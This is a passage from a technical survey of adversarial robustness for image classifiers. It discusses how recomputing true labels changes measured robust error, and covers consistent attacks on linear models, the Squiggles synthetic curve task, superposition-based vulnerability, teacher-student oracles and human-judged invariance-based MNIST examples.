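This holds for any distribution of inputs. Because robust error never falls as the attack grows, consistent robust error never falls either.

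For the model with m = 0.95, ρ is √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.312. A consistent attack of size 2 therefore does as much damage as an ordinary attack of size 0.62, for which the original-label formula gives an accuracy of 53.0%. The full step against the same model left a recomputed-label accuracy of 96.9%. A consistent attack would need ε = 6.4 to reduce accuracy to 4.6%, the level an ordinary attack reaches at ε = 2.

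| Error of the model with m = 0.95 | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent boundary error | 0% | 7.4% | 16.6% | 36.9% |
| Consistent robust error | 10.1% | 17.5% | 26.7% | 47.0% |
| One minus label-preserving accuracy | 10.1% | 33.9% | 59.9% | 92.3% |
| Robust error | 10.1% | 38.9% | 68.3% | 95.4% |

Vilucchio and colleagues also prove that, for Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, E_cns(ε) is at least ρ times E_rob(ε). At ε = 2 this guarantees a consistent robust error of at least 29.8%, while the actual value is 47.0%. The proof needs the Gaussian assumption because the bound fails if, for example, every input is correctly classified and lies between ρε and ε from the model's boundary. Robust error is then 100% and consistent robust error is zero. This can't happen with Gaussian inputs, which are densest around the boundary, so the share of inputs that an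 attack can reach grows less than in proportion to its size.

### Keeping the score and keeping the class

With noiseless labels, an attacker who only has to keep the true class may use every consistent attack and many other perturbations. This attacker does at least as much damage as a consistent one and at most as much as an unrestricted one:

E_cns(ε) ≤ 1 − P(ε) ≤ E_rob(ε).

Consistent robust error is therefore a lower bound on a model's vulnerability to label-preserving attacks, and standard robust error is an upper bound. The two bounds can be far apart. In the table, the error under label-preserving attacks at ε = 2 is 92.3%, which is close to the upper bound and almost twice the lower bound.

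For the earlier input with a true score of 0.80 and a model score of 0.50, a straight step of length 0.50 is enough to change the model's answer while the true class stays positive. A consistent attacker must also keep the true score at 0.80, which raises the required length to 0.50/0.312, or 1.60.

The gap widens as the model improves. With m = 0.999, the model gets 98.6% of unattacked inputs right. At ε = 2 its consistent robust error is only about 7%, but label-preserving attacks still succeed on 91% of inputs. These attacks push inputs up to the true boundary, into the thin wedge where the model's label is wrong. An evaluator who considers errors that close to the boundary excusable will prefer the 7% figure, but it also excludes attacks that change the true score only slightly and end well inside the original class.

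Vilucchio and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the true score may change by up to a small tolerance η. In the m = 0.95 example, the attacker would then move the input by η against w\* and by √(ε² − η²) along w⊥, which lowers the model's score by mη + ρ√(ε² − η²). With η = 0.25 and ε = 2, accuracy falls from 53% to 39%. However, inputs within η of the true boundary can now change class, so the resulting error is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on label-preserving vulnerability unless the evaluator separately forbids those changes.

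### Dimension and sample size

For Gaussian inputs with d independent coordinates of equal variance, the existence condition implies that a consistent attack can change the model's answer on a share 2Φ(ρr√d) − 1 of inputs, where r is ε divided by the typical input length. With ρ = 0.312 and r = 5%, this share rises from 12% for 100 coordinates to 88% for 10,000, although the angle between model and truth is the same. In high dimensions, a typical input is close to the model's boundary relative to its own length, so a small misalignment is enough for an attack to succeed.

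The variances of the coordinates also matter. Vilucchio and colleagues compare two models with the same correlation m, one with its misaligned weights on high-variance directions and the other with its misaligned weights on low-variance ones. The second model is more vulnerable because its scores are less spread out and so lie closer to zero, while the attacker can shift them just as far.

More training data reduces the misalignment, but if the true weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, even the best possible estimator keeps some misalignment as long as the number of samples is a fixed multiple of the dimension. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore call consistent attacks irreducible under their assumptions. If the true weights are discrete or sparse, exact recovery can become possible above a critical number of samples.

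The next results are for models fitted by adversarial training, which minimises the loss at the worst perturbation of each training input, with a ridge penalty on large weights. As the number of samples per dimension grows, all the errors fall. With very little data, robust error and consistent robust error start at the same value, because the fitted weights are almost orthogonal to the true ones and ρ is close to 1. Consistent robust error then falls faster, because more data both improves the model's accuracy and shrinks ρ.

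The part of the model orthogonal to the truth also explains why, with noiseless training data, a ridge penalty can reduce the error under consistent attacks but not on unattacked inputs. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, using the same restriction on perturbations, which they credit to earlier work. They studied linear regression, where the error is the squared difference between the predicted and true numbers. They split the error in the fitted weights into a part along the true weights and a part orthogonal to them. Without an attack, both parts count equally. Under an attack of size ε, the orthogonal part counts 1 + ε² times as much, and a further term that also depends on it increases its contribution further. The penalty helps under attack because it shrinks the orthogonal part faster than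 it increases the error along the true weights.

### Attacking latent variables

Vilucchio and colleagues also analyse attacks on latent variables, again with linear classifiers. The latent vector z has d coordinates, and its score ⟨w\*, z⟩ determines the class. The model observes p features,

x = Fz + u,

where F is a fixed matrix and u is random noise. If p is at least d, the first d features are noisy copies of the latent variables and the rest are pure noise. If p is smaller than d, the model sees noisy copies of only p of the latent variables.

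The attacker changes z to z + δ, and the noise u stays the same. A model with weights θ then has its score changed by ⟨θ, Fδ⟩, which equals ⟨Fᵀθ, δ⟩. The earlier argument applies with Fᵀθ in place of w, so an L2 attack exists if and only if

ε‖(Fᵀθ)⊥‖ ≥ |⟨θ, Fz + u⟩|.

Weights on the pure-noise features appear only on the right-hand side. They spread out the model's scores, but the attacker can't exploit them, so they make consistent attacks rarer. They also add noise to the model's answers. A low rate of successful attacks can therefore come from a model that relies partly on noise, and needs to be interpreted alongside the ordinary error rate.

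How much relabelling matters depends on whether the attacker perturbs z or x. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2022) also generates high-dimensional inputs from a few latent variables, but its attacker perturbs the observed input and the label stays fixed. The paper shows that the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also approaches the lowest possible adversarial error if σ, the smallest nonzero singular value of the generating matrix, grows fast enough with dimension. σ is the smallest factor by which the matrix stretches a latent change, so in their linear case an input perturbation of length ε corresponds to a latent change of at most ε/σ. When σ is large, few inputs can cross the true boundary, and the original label is nearly always right. This limit does not apply to an attacker who changes z directly, so label flips are a greater concern in latent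 attacks.

### More features than needed

A model is overparameterised when it has more parameters than the problem requires, here when p exceeds d. Vilucchio and colleagues vary p relative to the number of training samples n, with the training settings tuned for each case. Over the range they plot, adding features has three effects:

- Robust error stays roughly constant or rises slightly.
- Consistent boundary error does the same.
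- Consistent robust error falls, and falls faster when there is more data per latent variable.

A more accurate model has more correct answers for an attacker to overturn, so boundary error can rise. Consistent robust error can still fall, because it also includes the ordinary error rate, which falls. More data reduces all the errors at every level of overparameterisation, but no single level is best for every amount of data.

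The paper also predicts that these trends reverse when p/n becomes extremely large, with consistent robust error rising and consistent boundary error falling. This prediction looks doubtful because it relies on an expansion in which the model's correlation with the truth shrinks to zero, so that ordinary error approaches 50%. A simple learner does better in the same setting. Its weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. As p grows without limit, the noise in its score on a new input vanishes, and the squared correlation between its score and the true score tends to 2α/(2α + π), where α is the number of samples per latent variable. With α = 2, the learner's error is about 23%. Logistic regression with a strong ridge penalty approaches this learner, so its error should not approach 50% either. The trends over the plotted range do not depend on the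 expansion, and simulations with 500 latent variables support them.

The abstract of Vilucchio and colleagues' paper on the ICML website still gives an earlier, simpler conclusion, that vulnerability to label-preserving perturbations grows with overparameterisation. In the final text, this holds for consistent boundary error over the plotted range, but not for consistent robust error.

### Experiments beyond the Gaussian model

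The appendix repeats the analysis with latent variables computed from real images. Vilucchio and colleagues used zeros and ones from MNIST, and sandals and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST. They multiplied each image by a random matrix to get 392 numbers, then took the cosine and sine of each number to get 784 latent variables. They fitted one linear classifier to these variables to define the true labels and trained a second on noisy features of the variables. They attacked 1,000 test inputs and averaged the results over ten runs. Consistent boundary error again rose with overparameterisation, while consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of training data.

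This experiment suggests that the main pattern does not depend on Gaussian inputs. It is weaker evidence about real images, because the label is the first classifier's output rather than what a person sees in the picture. The attacked latent vector also usually matches no image, because the squares of a cosine and sine of the same number must add up to 1 and the attack does not preserve this sum.

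Another experiment keeps the Gaussian latent variables but replaces the linear model with a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. The network's inputs were between 1,000 and 16,000 features of 1,000 latent variables. PGD searched for attacks in 50 steps from five random starting points, removing any component of the perturbation along w\* after each step. As the number of features grew, robust error and consistent boundary error rose while consistent robust error fell, as in the linear model. As with any PGD search, the measured errors are lower bounds. The identity E_cns(ε) = E_rob(ρε) has no direct equivalent here, because a network's gradient varies between inputs and no single ρ describes it.

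### What the theory needs to know

The exact results require linear classifiers, and the formulas for average errors also require Gaussian inputs. The latent model can imitate a network whose first layer is fixed at random values, but not one that learns its own features. Vilucchio and colleagues suggest relaxing both restrictions in future work.

It is harder to do without knowing the true weights. An attacker needs w\* to know which directions are allowed, and an evaluator needs it to check that the score has not changed. People who label a perturbed image usually give a class, not a score, so they can confirm that an attack preserved the label but not that it was consistent. Donhauser and colleagues also point out that, in linear regression, training on consistent perturbations effectively gives the learner the direction of the true weights, and without noise the learner recovers them.

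## Neural networks on synthetic data whose true label can be recomputed

An evaluator who generates the test images can also write the rule that labels them. This rule gives the true class of every image the generator can draw, so it allows exact relabelling on tasks too hard for a linear classifier. Kindermans and Staats built such a task for their 2022 study, in which a network's accuracy fell and then rose as the attacks got larger. Of two other groups, one recomputes labels with a simpler rule that picks the largest of several sums, and the other uses a second neural network.

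### From latent variables to an image and a label

In the Squiggles task, each image is a 60 × 60 greyscale drawing of one curve, and the classifier has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. People can do this by eye, although small crossings are hard to spot.

In the main version, SineNet, 1,200 latent variables describe a curve as a sum of 300 waves. Wave i has a horizontal amplitude aᵢ, a vertical amplitude bᵢ, a frequency ωᵢ and a phase φᵢ. As t runs from −2 to 2, the curve passes through the points

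( Σ aᵢ sin(ωᵢt + φᵢ), Σ bᵢ sin(ωᵢt + φᵢ) ).

The generator draws the amplitudes and frequencies from a standard normal distribution and the phases evenly from 0 to 2π. It then works in four steps:

1. It computes 100 points on the curve at equal intervals of t.
2. It joins neighbouring points with straight segments and checks whether the resulting path crosses itself. This check gives the label.
3. It centres the 100 points and rescales them so that the larger of the curve's width and height fills 80% of the frame.
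4. It sets the brightness of each pixel to exp(−r²), where r is the distance from the pixel to the nearest of the 100 points, measured in pixel widths.

The label and the image come from the same 100 points, so the label is correct for any latent vector an attacker might choose.

To attack the latent variables, PGD needs the gradient of the model's loss with respect to them. Steps 1, 3 and 4 are continuous and have derivatives almost everywhere, so the chain rule gives

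∇\_z L = Jᵀ ∇\_x L,

where z is the latent vector, x is the image, and J holds the derivative of every pixel with respect to every latent variable. PGD moves z along this gradient, the generator redraws the image, and the process repeats. Step 2 has no useful derivative because the label jumps from one class to the other. The search does not need one, since the evaluator can run the crossing check after the attack has finished.

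Kindermans and Staats used nine attack sizes ε, measured in L2 norm and doubling from 0.01875 to 4.8, with 100 PGD steps of length ε/25 for each. These sizes are small compared with the natural variation in the latent variables. Under the distributions above, a typical latent vector is about 43 from the average one, so the largest attack size is about 11% of that distance.

An earlier study, *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), also attacked latent variables directly, using synthetic letters with a known manifold (the set of images a generator can produce) for each class. Kindermans and Staats object that separate manifolds for each class leave no true boundary in the latent space, so one can't measure the distance to it or detect a label flip. In Squiggles, both classes share one latent space, and an attack can turn a curve that crosses itself into one that does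 not.

### Estimating how difficult an image is

The distance from a latent vector to the true boundary measures how easy a sample is to classify, independently of the classifier being tested. There is no formula for this distance, so Kindermans and Staats searched for the boundary with another PGD attack. They ran it at each of the nine sizes, recomputed the true label each time, and took the smallest size that changed the label as their estimate of the distance.

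This search also needs a network to supply gradients. Using the network under test could introduce that network's mistakes into the estimates, so Kindermans and Staats used a second network. They trained it on curves from a different generator, Taylor, which draws polynomials from only 14 latent variables. The second network classified 97.59% of SineNet images correctly, so its gradients should usually point roughly towards the true boundary.

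The estimated distance from an image to the boundary can be too large but not too small. If the label changes at size ε, the boundary must lie within ε. An unchanged label is weaker evidence that the boundary is farther away, because the search may have gone in the wrong direction, or crossed the boundary and come back.

The tested network was a ResNet-34, an image classifier with 34 layers. It trained on 66,355,200 SineNet images, about 55 times as many as the ImageNet photograph collection contains, and never processed the same image twice. This was meant to approximate unlimited data, so that errors would not simply reflect a small training set. The network classified 98.75% of 98,304 test images correctly. With the same number of training steps, accuracy was 89.35% when the training set had only 32,758 different images and 97.95% when it had about two million.

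### Where the errors lie

About 6% of ordinary test images were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 53% of the images that the network misclassified. Since the overall error rate was 1.25%, the network must have misclassified about 11% of the images within that distance but only about 0.6% of the rest. Distance from the true boundary therefore strongly predicted error even without an attack.

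Kindermans and Staats then compared the errors caused by attacks on the latent variables with those caused by attacks on the pixels.

| Test condition | Accuracy | Where the errors lie relative to the true boundary |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.75% | 53% within 0.01875 |
| Latent attack, ε = 0.075 | 94.8% | Closer than typical images, but further than typical test errors |
| Pixel attack, ε = 0.15 | 12.86% | About as far as typical images |
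| Same pixel attack, network trained with pixel noise | 92.84% | About as close as typical test errors |

The pixel attack worked on almost any image, even easy ones. At ε = 0.15, the root-mean-square change in the pixels was only about 0.0025 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which people could hardly see. The crossing check can't label the attacked images because it needs the 100 points of a curve, and the altered pixels generally don't match any curve. The pixel results therefore use the original labels, which is reasonable for such a small change. The distances in the pixel rows were measured before the attack.

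Kindermans and Staats suspected that pixel attacks succeed because they move images off the manifold, into a region where the network was not trained. To test this, they trained another network on images with random noise added to every pixel, keeping the original labels. The noise had a typical L2 length of 4.8, 32 times the size of the pixel attack. The noisy images then covered the region where the attack searches, and 92% of the errors under attack disappeared.

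This result supports their explanation but does not prove it, since training with noise may also make a network less sensitive to small changes for other reasons. In a further test, most of the effect of attacks on the noise-trained network still came from changes that the generator could not have produced, even though these changes were concentrated on the relevant part of the curve. Noise training also helped less at higher resolution. With images of 120 × 120 pixels, the noise-trained network scored 88.52% at ε = 0.30, which gives the same average change per pixel as ε = 0.15 at the lower resolution.

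The 12.86% figure is accuracy on the original labels and the 94.8% figure is accuracy on the recomputed labels, so they should be compared with care. The latent attack changed the network's answer on many images, but the true class often changed too. Restricting the attack to the manifold therefore reduced the number of mistakes, but this does not mean that the network's answers were stable.

Kindermans and Staats call the remaining latent errors "somewhat excusable" because many lie close to the true boundary and look ambiguous. The boundary distances support the claim that many are close, but the claim that they look ambiguous rests on looking through examples. They did not measure how often people make the same mistakes. They also found some errors relatively far from the boundary, and they accept that these may be truly adversarial.

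### The accuracy curve under latent attacks

Accuracy under the latent attack reached its lowest value, 94.8%, at ε = 0.075 and rose at larger attack sizes. Kindermans and Staats plot the later values but do not give the numbers. A second plot shows that the share of images whose true class the attack left unchanged fell as ε grew, which fits their explanation that label flips become more common.

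For example, an attack on a curve with a small loop might shrink the loop until the crossing is almost invisible. If the network then outputs "no crossing", it is wrong. A slightly larger attack removes the crossing, and the same output becomes correct. Pulling the strands further apart turns the image into an easy example of a curve that does not cross itself.

The second plot makes it unlikely that the curve rose because the attack was failing. With two classes, a prediction matches the original label only if the true class is unchanged and the network is right, or the true class has changed and the network is wrong. Original-label accuracy therefore differs from the share of points whose class is unchanged by at most the recomputed error rate, which never exceeded 5.2%. The unchanged share fell with attack size, so original-label accuracy must have fallen with it, staying within about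 five percentage points of it. The larger attacks were still changing the network's answers, usually along with the true class.

Kindermans and Staats have less direct evidence for their other claim, that the attacked images became easier. They do not report separate accuracies for images whose class changed and images whose class stayed the same, or how far the attacked images lay from the true boundary. They could measure both with the same generator by running the boundary search from the attacked latent vectors instead of the original ones.

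For two nearly parallel linear classifiers, the worst full step roughly doubles the error rate. The Squiggles network's error rate rose about fourfold, from 1.25% to 5.2%, so its boundary must differ from the true one by more than a slight tilt. At the higher resolution, the network was more accurate and its accuracy fell less, from 99.59% to 98.62% under the most effective latent attack.

The minimum accuracy of 94.8% may be higher than the worst-case accuracy over all attack sizes, because the network may get one image wrong only at ε = 0.075 and another only at 0.6. Counting an image as wrong if any of the nine attacks caused an error would give 94.8% or lower, without new attacks.

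### The largest of several sums

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) uses a much simpler oracle. Each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, divided into k groups of p numbers, and its true class is the group with the largest sum. Attacks change these numbers directly, so summing each group again gives the true class of the attacked input.

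The rule also gives a simple formula for how easy a sample is, measured by its L2 distance to the true boundary. If G is the gap between the two largest sums, this distance is G/√(2p), as long as the numbers stay between 0 and 1. The smallest change that closes the gap lowers every number in the leading group and raises every number in the second group by the same amount.

The classifier compresses the input into m hidden values and then computes one score for each of the k classes. When m is smaller than k, the classes cannot all have independent directions in the hidden space, so evidence for one class also changes the scores of others. This sharing of dimensions is called superposition, and the resulting effect between classes is called interference. Stevinson and colleagues tested whether interference alone is enough to make a network vulnerable. Because an attack can also change the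 true class, they counted an attack as successful only if the model's prediction changed and the recomputed class did not.

A small example, with weights chosen for easy arithmetic, shows the difference. There are three groups of two numbers and only two hidden values. The directions for classes A, B and C are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). If the group sums are s\_A, s\_B and s\_C, the model's three scores are:

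- A: s\_A − 0.6 s\_C
- B: s\_B + 0.8 s\_C
- C: −0.6 s\_A + 0.8 s\_B + s\_C

| Input | Group A | Group B | Group C | True class | Scores for A, B, C | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.0 | A | 0.94, 0.78, 0.06 | A |
| Valid attack | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.1 | A | 0.82, 0.94, 0.26 | B |
| Label flip | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.0 | B | 0.74, 0.98, 0.34 | B |

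The valid attack changes only group C. Group A still has the largest sum, but the extra evidence for C lowers the score for A and raises the score for B, so the model wrongly answers B. The label flip moves evidence from A to B until B has the larger sum, and the model correctly answers B. Scoring against the original label would count both as successful attacks.

The same vector shows how accuracy can recover in this task. Stevinson and colleagues prove that the most efficient L2 attack from one class to another changes each number in proportion to its effect on the difference between the two scores. In the example, this attack lowers each number in group A by one unit, raises each number in group B by one unit and raises each number in group C by 1.4 units. The model's answer changes to B at ε ≈ 0.06, but the true class changes to B only at ε ≈ 0.21. The model is therefore wrong at ε =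 0.1 but right at ε = 0.3.

Stevinson and colleagues' rule would count this attack as a failure at ε = 0.3, although a smaller valid attack exists. A low success count at a large attack size could therefore mean that the attack moved inputs past the points the network misclassifies.

### What the recomputed class revealed about interference

When m equalled k, the network could give each class its own direction, and Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts at any size they tested. Any perturbation that changed the model's answer also changed the true class. If the attacks had been scored against the original labels, many of these perturbations would have counted as successes, and the network would have looked vulnerable even though there was no interference.

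They define robust accuracy as the share of inputs classified correctly after the attack. At ε = 0.2, it fell steeply as more classes shared each hidden value.

| Robust accuracy by number of classes | k = m | k = 2m | k = 3m | k = 4m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden values (m = 2) | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five hidden values (m = 5) | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

It is unclear from the definition whether "correctly" refers to the original or the recomputed class, but the 98.7% score for two classes (k = m = 2) suggests the recomputed class. With one number per group, drawn independently, an L2 attack of size 0.2 can change the true class of at least 28% of inputs with some nonzero evidence, so an accurate model could not score 98.7% against the original labels under a strong attack.

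The 92.0% for k = m = 5 is harder to reconcile with the absence of successful attacks. The model may have misclassified some of the remaining 8% before the attack. Others may be invariance-based adversarial examples. These are errors under the recomputed label, but they do not count as successful attacks because the model's answer has not changed.

Recomputed labels also matter when researchers test whether an attack made for one model fools another. A perturbation that changes the true label also changes the answer of every accurate model, so scoring against the original label would make attacks seem to transfer well. Stevinson and colleagues counted only attacks that left the true class unchanged, so label flips cannot explain why the success rate on a second model ranged from 5% to 98%. The rate was lowest when the training inputs were uncorrelated and highest when correlations between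 them led different models to arrange their class directions in the same way.

Stevinson and colleagues repeated parts of the study on photographs. No formula gives a photograph's true class, so they made the usual assumption that the original label still holds after the attack. This is reasonable because their largest attack on photographs was 8/255 per pixel, but they could check exactly for label flips only on the synthetic task. They do not report a curve of recomputed-label accuracy against attack size for either kind of data.

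### A second network as the oracle

In *Understanding Robustness in Teacher-Student Setting*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021) replace the rule with a trained neural network, the teacher, and train another network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The teacher's output is the true label by definition, so the teacher has no adversarial examples and, like Ma and Ying's teacher, can label any input.

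The inputs in this study were CIFAR-10 photographs, so only the labels were synthetic. The teacher was a convolutional network with four layers, and the student had the same layout with about 10% more channels in each layer. Both are far smaller than current image models.

Yang and colleagues define two attacks on the student f, with f\* as the teacher:

- The data-adversarial attack looks for the z in B(x, ε) that maximises L(f(z), y), where y is the original label.
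- The oracle-adversarial attack looks for the z in B(x, ε) that maximises L(f(z), f\*(z)), where f\*(z) is the teacher's output for the perturbed input.

The first is the ordinary attack, which treats the teacher's answer as constant throughout the ball, so it can move past the points where the student is wrong. The second compares the student with the teacher at every step. It needs the gradients of both networks because moving z also changes the teacher's output.

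In their experiments, Yang and colleagues maximised the distance between the two networks' logits, the raw class scores from which each network picks its answer. This only approximates a search for worst-case disagreement. For example, teacher logits of (5, 1) and student logits of (9, 1) are far apart but give the same answer, while logits of (2.0, 1.9) and (1.9, 2.0) are close together but give different answers. A search for large distances can therefore miss an actual disagreement, and the resulting accuracy could still rise with attack size. The experiments used adversarial training at only one size, 10/255 per pixel, and the paper does not report an accuracy curve that could show such a rise.

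### Training on the old label or the teacher's label

The choice of label also affects adversarial training, because the student learns from attacked inputs. Suppose the true class is positive above 0 and negative below, and the training set contains 0.1 and −0.1. With ε = 0.3, an attacker can move 0.1 to −0.2 and −0.1 to 0.2. Training with the old labels teaches the student to answer "positive" at −0.2 and "negative" at 0.2, both of which are wrong. Recomputing the labels at the new points corrects both errors.

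Yang and colleagues call these two methods label-target and teacher-target training, and argue that the second is more accurate because it accounts for the change in the input. Their main experiment compares a student trained on oracle-adversarial examples with one trained on the teacher's logits for unperturbed photographs. They score each student by how often its answer matches the teacher's on the attacked input.

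| Attack after 300 rounds of training | Adversarial training | Standard training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 88.20% | 74.39% |
| PGD, L2 | 96.31% | 94.01% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.28% | 91.12% |
| Carlini–Wagner, an optimisation attack | 92.63% | 86.19% |
| Transfer from a separately trained network | 46.99% | 43.48% |

Adversarial training improved agreement with the teacher under every attack, but the transfer attack reduced agreement far more than the attacks with direct access to the student's gradients. Direct access should normally make an attack stronger, so the high scores in the first four rows may overstate agreement with the teacher. One possible reason is the mismatch between logit distance and class disagreement.

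The standard student had no adversarial training, so the table does not show whether recomputed labels are better than old ones. The closest comparison involves confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which gives an attacked input a softened version of its old label. At half the allowed perturbation, with the method's parameter set to 10, the old class keeps about 0.1% of its original weight, and the rest is spread equally over all ten classes. At the full perturbation, every class gets 10%.

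Students trained this way matched the teacher on 47% to 52% of attacked inputs, compared with 84% for the student trained on oracle-adversarial examples. This gap does not isolate the effect of recomputing labels. The softened labels train the student to be unsure about strongly perturbed inputs, while the score measures only whether it picks the teacher's class. The two methods also used different searches to create their training examples. A fair test would be to train two students on the same perturbed images, one with the original hard labels and one with the hard labels the teacher assigns after the perturbation.

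Smaller gaps in the study are even harder to interpret, because the same method, standard training on the teacher's logits for 300 rounds, scored 74.39% in one table, 62.77% in another and 61.73% in a third.

The study gives clearer evidence that detailed labels help. When the student learned from all the teacher's logits on unperturbed photographs, it matched the teacher on 62.77% of attacked inputs, compared with 25.79% when it learned only from the teacher's chosen class. Unlike a class label, the logits contain information about how close the teacher is to changing its answer. None of the training images had been attacked, so this comparison tests the effect of the amount of information in the label.

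Yang and colleagues explain the benefit of adversarial training much as the Squiggles study does. They prove for two-layer networks that, if the training data occupy only part of the input space, a student can match the teacher there and still differ from it elsewhere. Attacked inputs extend the training data into directions that ordinary photographs hardly cover. The teacher can supply the right answers in those directions, whereas the Squiggles generator can only label images that correspond to a curve.

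*Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* (2023) describes a later method that also uses the teacher to search for training perturbations. A ResNet-18 student trained this way reached 54.23% robust accuracy on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores predictions on attacked photographs against the original labels. This score can be compared with those of other defences, but it does not measure how often the student agrees with its teacher on the attacked image.

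The main weakness of a neural teacher is that its labels are true only by definition. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network's predicted class usually changes somewhere within 10/255 of a photograph, even when people see no change in the object. A student that copied this teacher perfectly would score 100% while making mistakes that people find obvious. Yang and colleagues do not report how often their attacks changed the teacher's class, or how often people would have agreed with the new class.

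## Handwritten digits relabelled by people

People can label an attacked digit by looking at it, so the label doesn't depend on a second network's mistakes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and several co-authors used human labels to study excessive invariance, where a classifier gives the same answer after a change that alters the true class. Ordinary adversarial attacks test for the opposite fault, excessive sensitivity, where a classifier changes its answer although the true class is unchanged.

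*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) credits Jacobsen and colleagues with first pointing out excessive invariance, in 2018. They used invertible networks, which let a researcher compute the input from the network's internal values. The researcher can keep the values that decide the class, replace the rest with those of another picture, and compute the resulting image. People may see a different object in it, but the network still assigns it the same class. The later work on handwritten digits applies to any classifier, invertible or not.

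### Two classifiers that miss a change of class

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes an MNIST classifier that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before passing the image to a network. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so an L∞ perturbation below about 0.5 rarely changes the rounded image. This classifier is therefore very robust when scored against the original labels. But an attacker can add a stroke with a brightness of 0.49, which people see clearly but the rounding removes. A one can then look like a four to a person while the classifier still outputs "one".

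In their other example, a formula can compute the true label. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, and its class depends on whether its L2 length is 1 or 1.3, so the two classes form an inner and an outer sphere. The classifier computes the length from only 490 of the numbers. It still gets nearly 100% of ordinary test points right, because the ten missing numbers usually contribute very little to the length.

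On a typical inner point, the 490 numbers have a length of about 0.99 and the other ten a length of about 0.14. If the attacker increases the ten until their length is 0.84, the whole input has a length of 1.3 and belongs to the outer class, but the classifier still measures 0.99 and outputs "inner". This perturbation has an L2 size of about 0.70, whereas a step straight outwards reaches the outer sphere after 0.30. The classifier correctly labels the point reached by the straight step, so an evaluator who tested only that shortest route would miss the fault.

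From the outer sphere, an attacker can instead shrink the 490 numbers and enlarge the ten, keeping the total length at 1.3. The true class stays the same, but the classifier switches to "inner". Jacobsen and colleagues found that, among attacks that end on one of the spheres, ordinary attacks worked only from the outer sphere and invariance-based attacks only from the inner one. Testing with ordinary attacks alone would therefore make the classifier look flawless on the inner sphere.

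### Building the examples without a classifier

For MNIST, Jacobsen and colleagues built invariance-based examples without consulting the classifiers they meant to test. One method limits the L0 size of the perturbation, which is the number of pixels that change. It has five steps:

1. Take a test digit and collect the training digits of every other class. Allow each training digit to rotate by up to 20 degrees, shift by up to 6 of the image's 28 pixels, shear by up to 20% and change size by up to 50%.
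2. Choose the transformed digit that differs from the test digit in the fewest pixels.
3. Mark the pixels where the two differ in brightness by more than 0.5, and group them into regions with a clustering algorithm.
4. Copy every possible combination of these regions into the test digit. Three regions give eight candidates.
5. Use a generative network, trained to produce digits of a given class, to estimate which candidate is a plausible member of the new class.

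For example, to turn an 8 into a 3, the attacker mainly has to remove the strokes on the left. The nearest 3 may also have a longer tail at the bottom, but copying the tail would add pixels that people don't need to recognise a 3. Selecting regions in this way halved the number of changed pixels on average. Over 1,000 examples, the attack changed a mean of 25.9 of the 784 pixels, or about 3%.

The other method limits the L∞ size. The researchers choose a suitable target class, such as 7 or 4 for a 1, and find an aligned target digit t. They then move every pixel of the test digit x towards the target by at most ε:

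x′ᵢ = xᵢ + clip(tᵢ − xᵢ, −ε, ε),

where clip cuts off any value outside the range from −ε to ε.

With ε = 0.3, a stroke that the target lacks fades from 1.0 to 0.7, and a stroke that only the target has appears at 0.3. With ε = 0.4, the old and new strokes are almost equally bright, at 0.6 and 0.4. With ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey square. A classifier can give that square only one label, so it misclassifies, by the original labels, every digit from the other nine classes.

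Neither method uses the tested classifier, so the same examples can be used to test any number of classifiers. But a classifier may also fail to detect changes that these methods never try. The methods also rely on comparing images pixel by pixel, which makes sense for centred digits but much less for photographs.

### What forty people saw

Jacobsen and colleagues made an L0 and an L∞ version of each of 100 randomly chosen test digits. They then showed images to 40 people, half of them unmodified images and half a random mix of the two attacks. If each person saw 100 images, about ten people judged each attacked image.

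The researchers counted people as agreeing on a label if at least 70% of those who saw the digit chose it. They also report a success rate that appears to use a looser rule, taking the most common answer as the label.

| 2019 study, 100 digits per attack | Agreed on a new label | Agreed on the original label | No agreement | New label by most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 25 pixels changed | 48 | 34 | 18 | 55 |
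| L∞, ε = 0.3 | 14 | 74 | 12 | 21 |

The workshop paper's headline figures of 55% and 21% are in the last column. The 70% rule is stricter, but not very strict with ten judges. If each judge were equally likely to see the old digit or the new one, at least seven of ten would choose the new one about one time in six.

Everyone correctly labelled the same 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% of people correctly labelled each of the other two. No formula is available for a digit's distance from the true boundary, but disagreement about an attacked digit is therefore a rough sign that the attack has left it near that boundary.

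*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to a larger attack size. It again reports success rates of 55% for the L0 attack and 21% for the L∞ attack at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.4, the automatic L∞ attack changed the human label of 39% of digits. When the researchers altered digits by hand in a pixel editor, they succeeded 88% of the time at the same size, so the automatic attack missed many digits that could be changed to another class within that limit.

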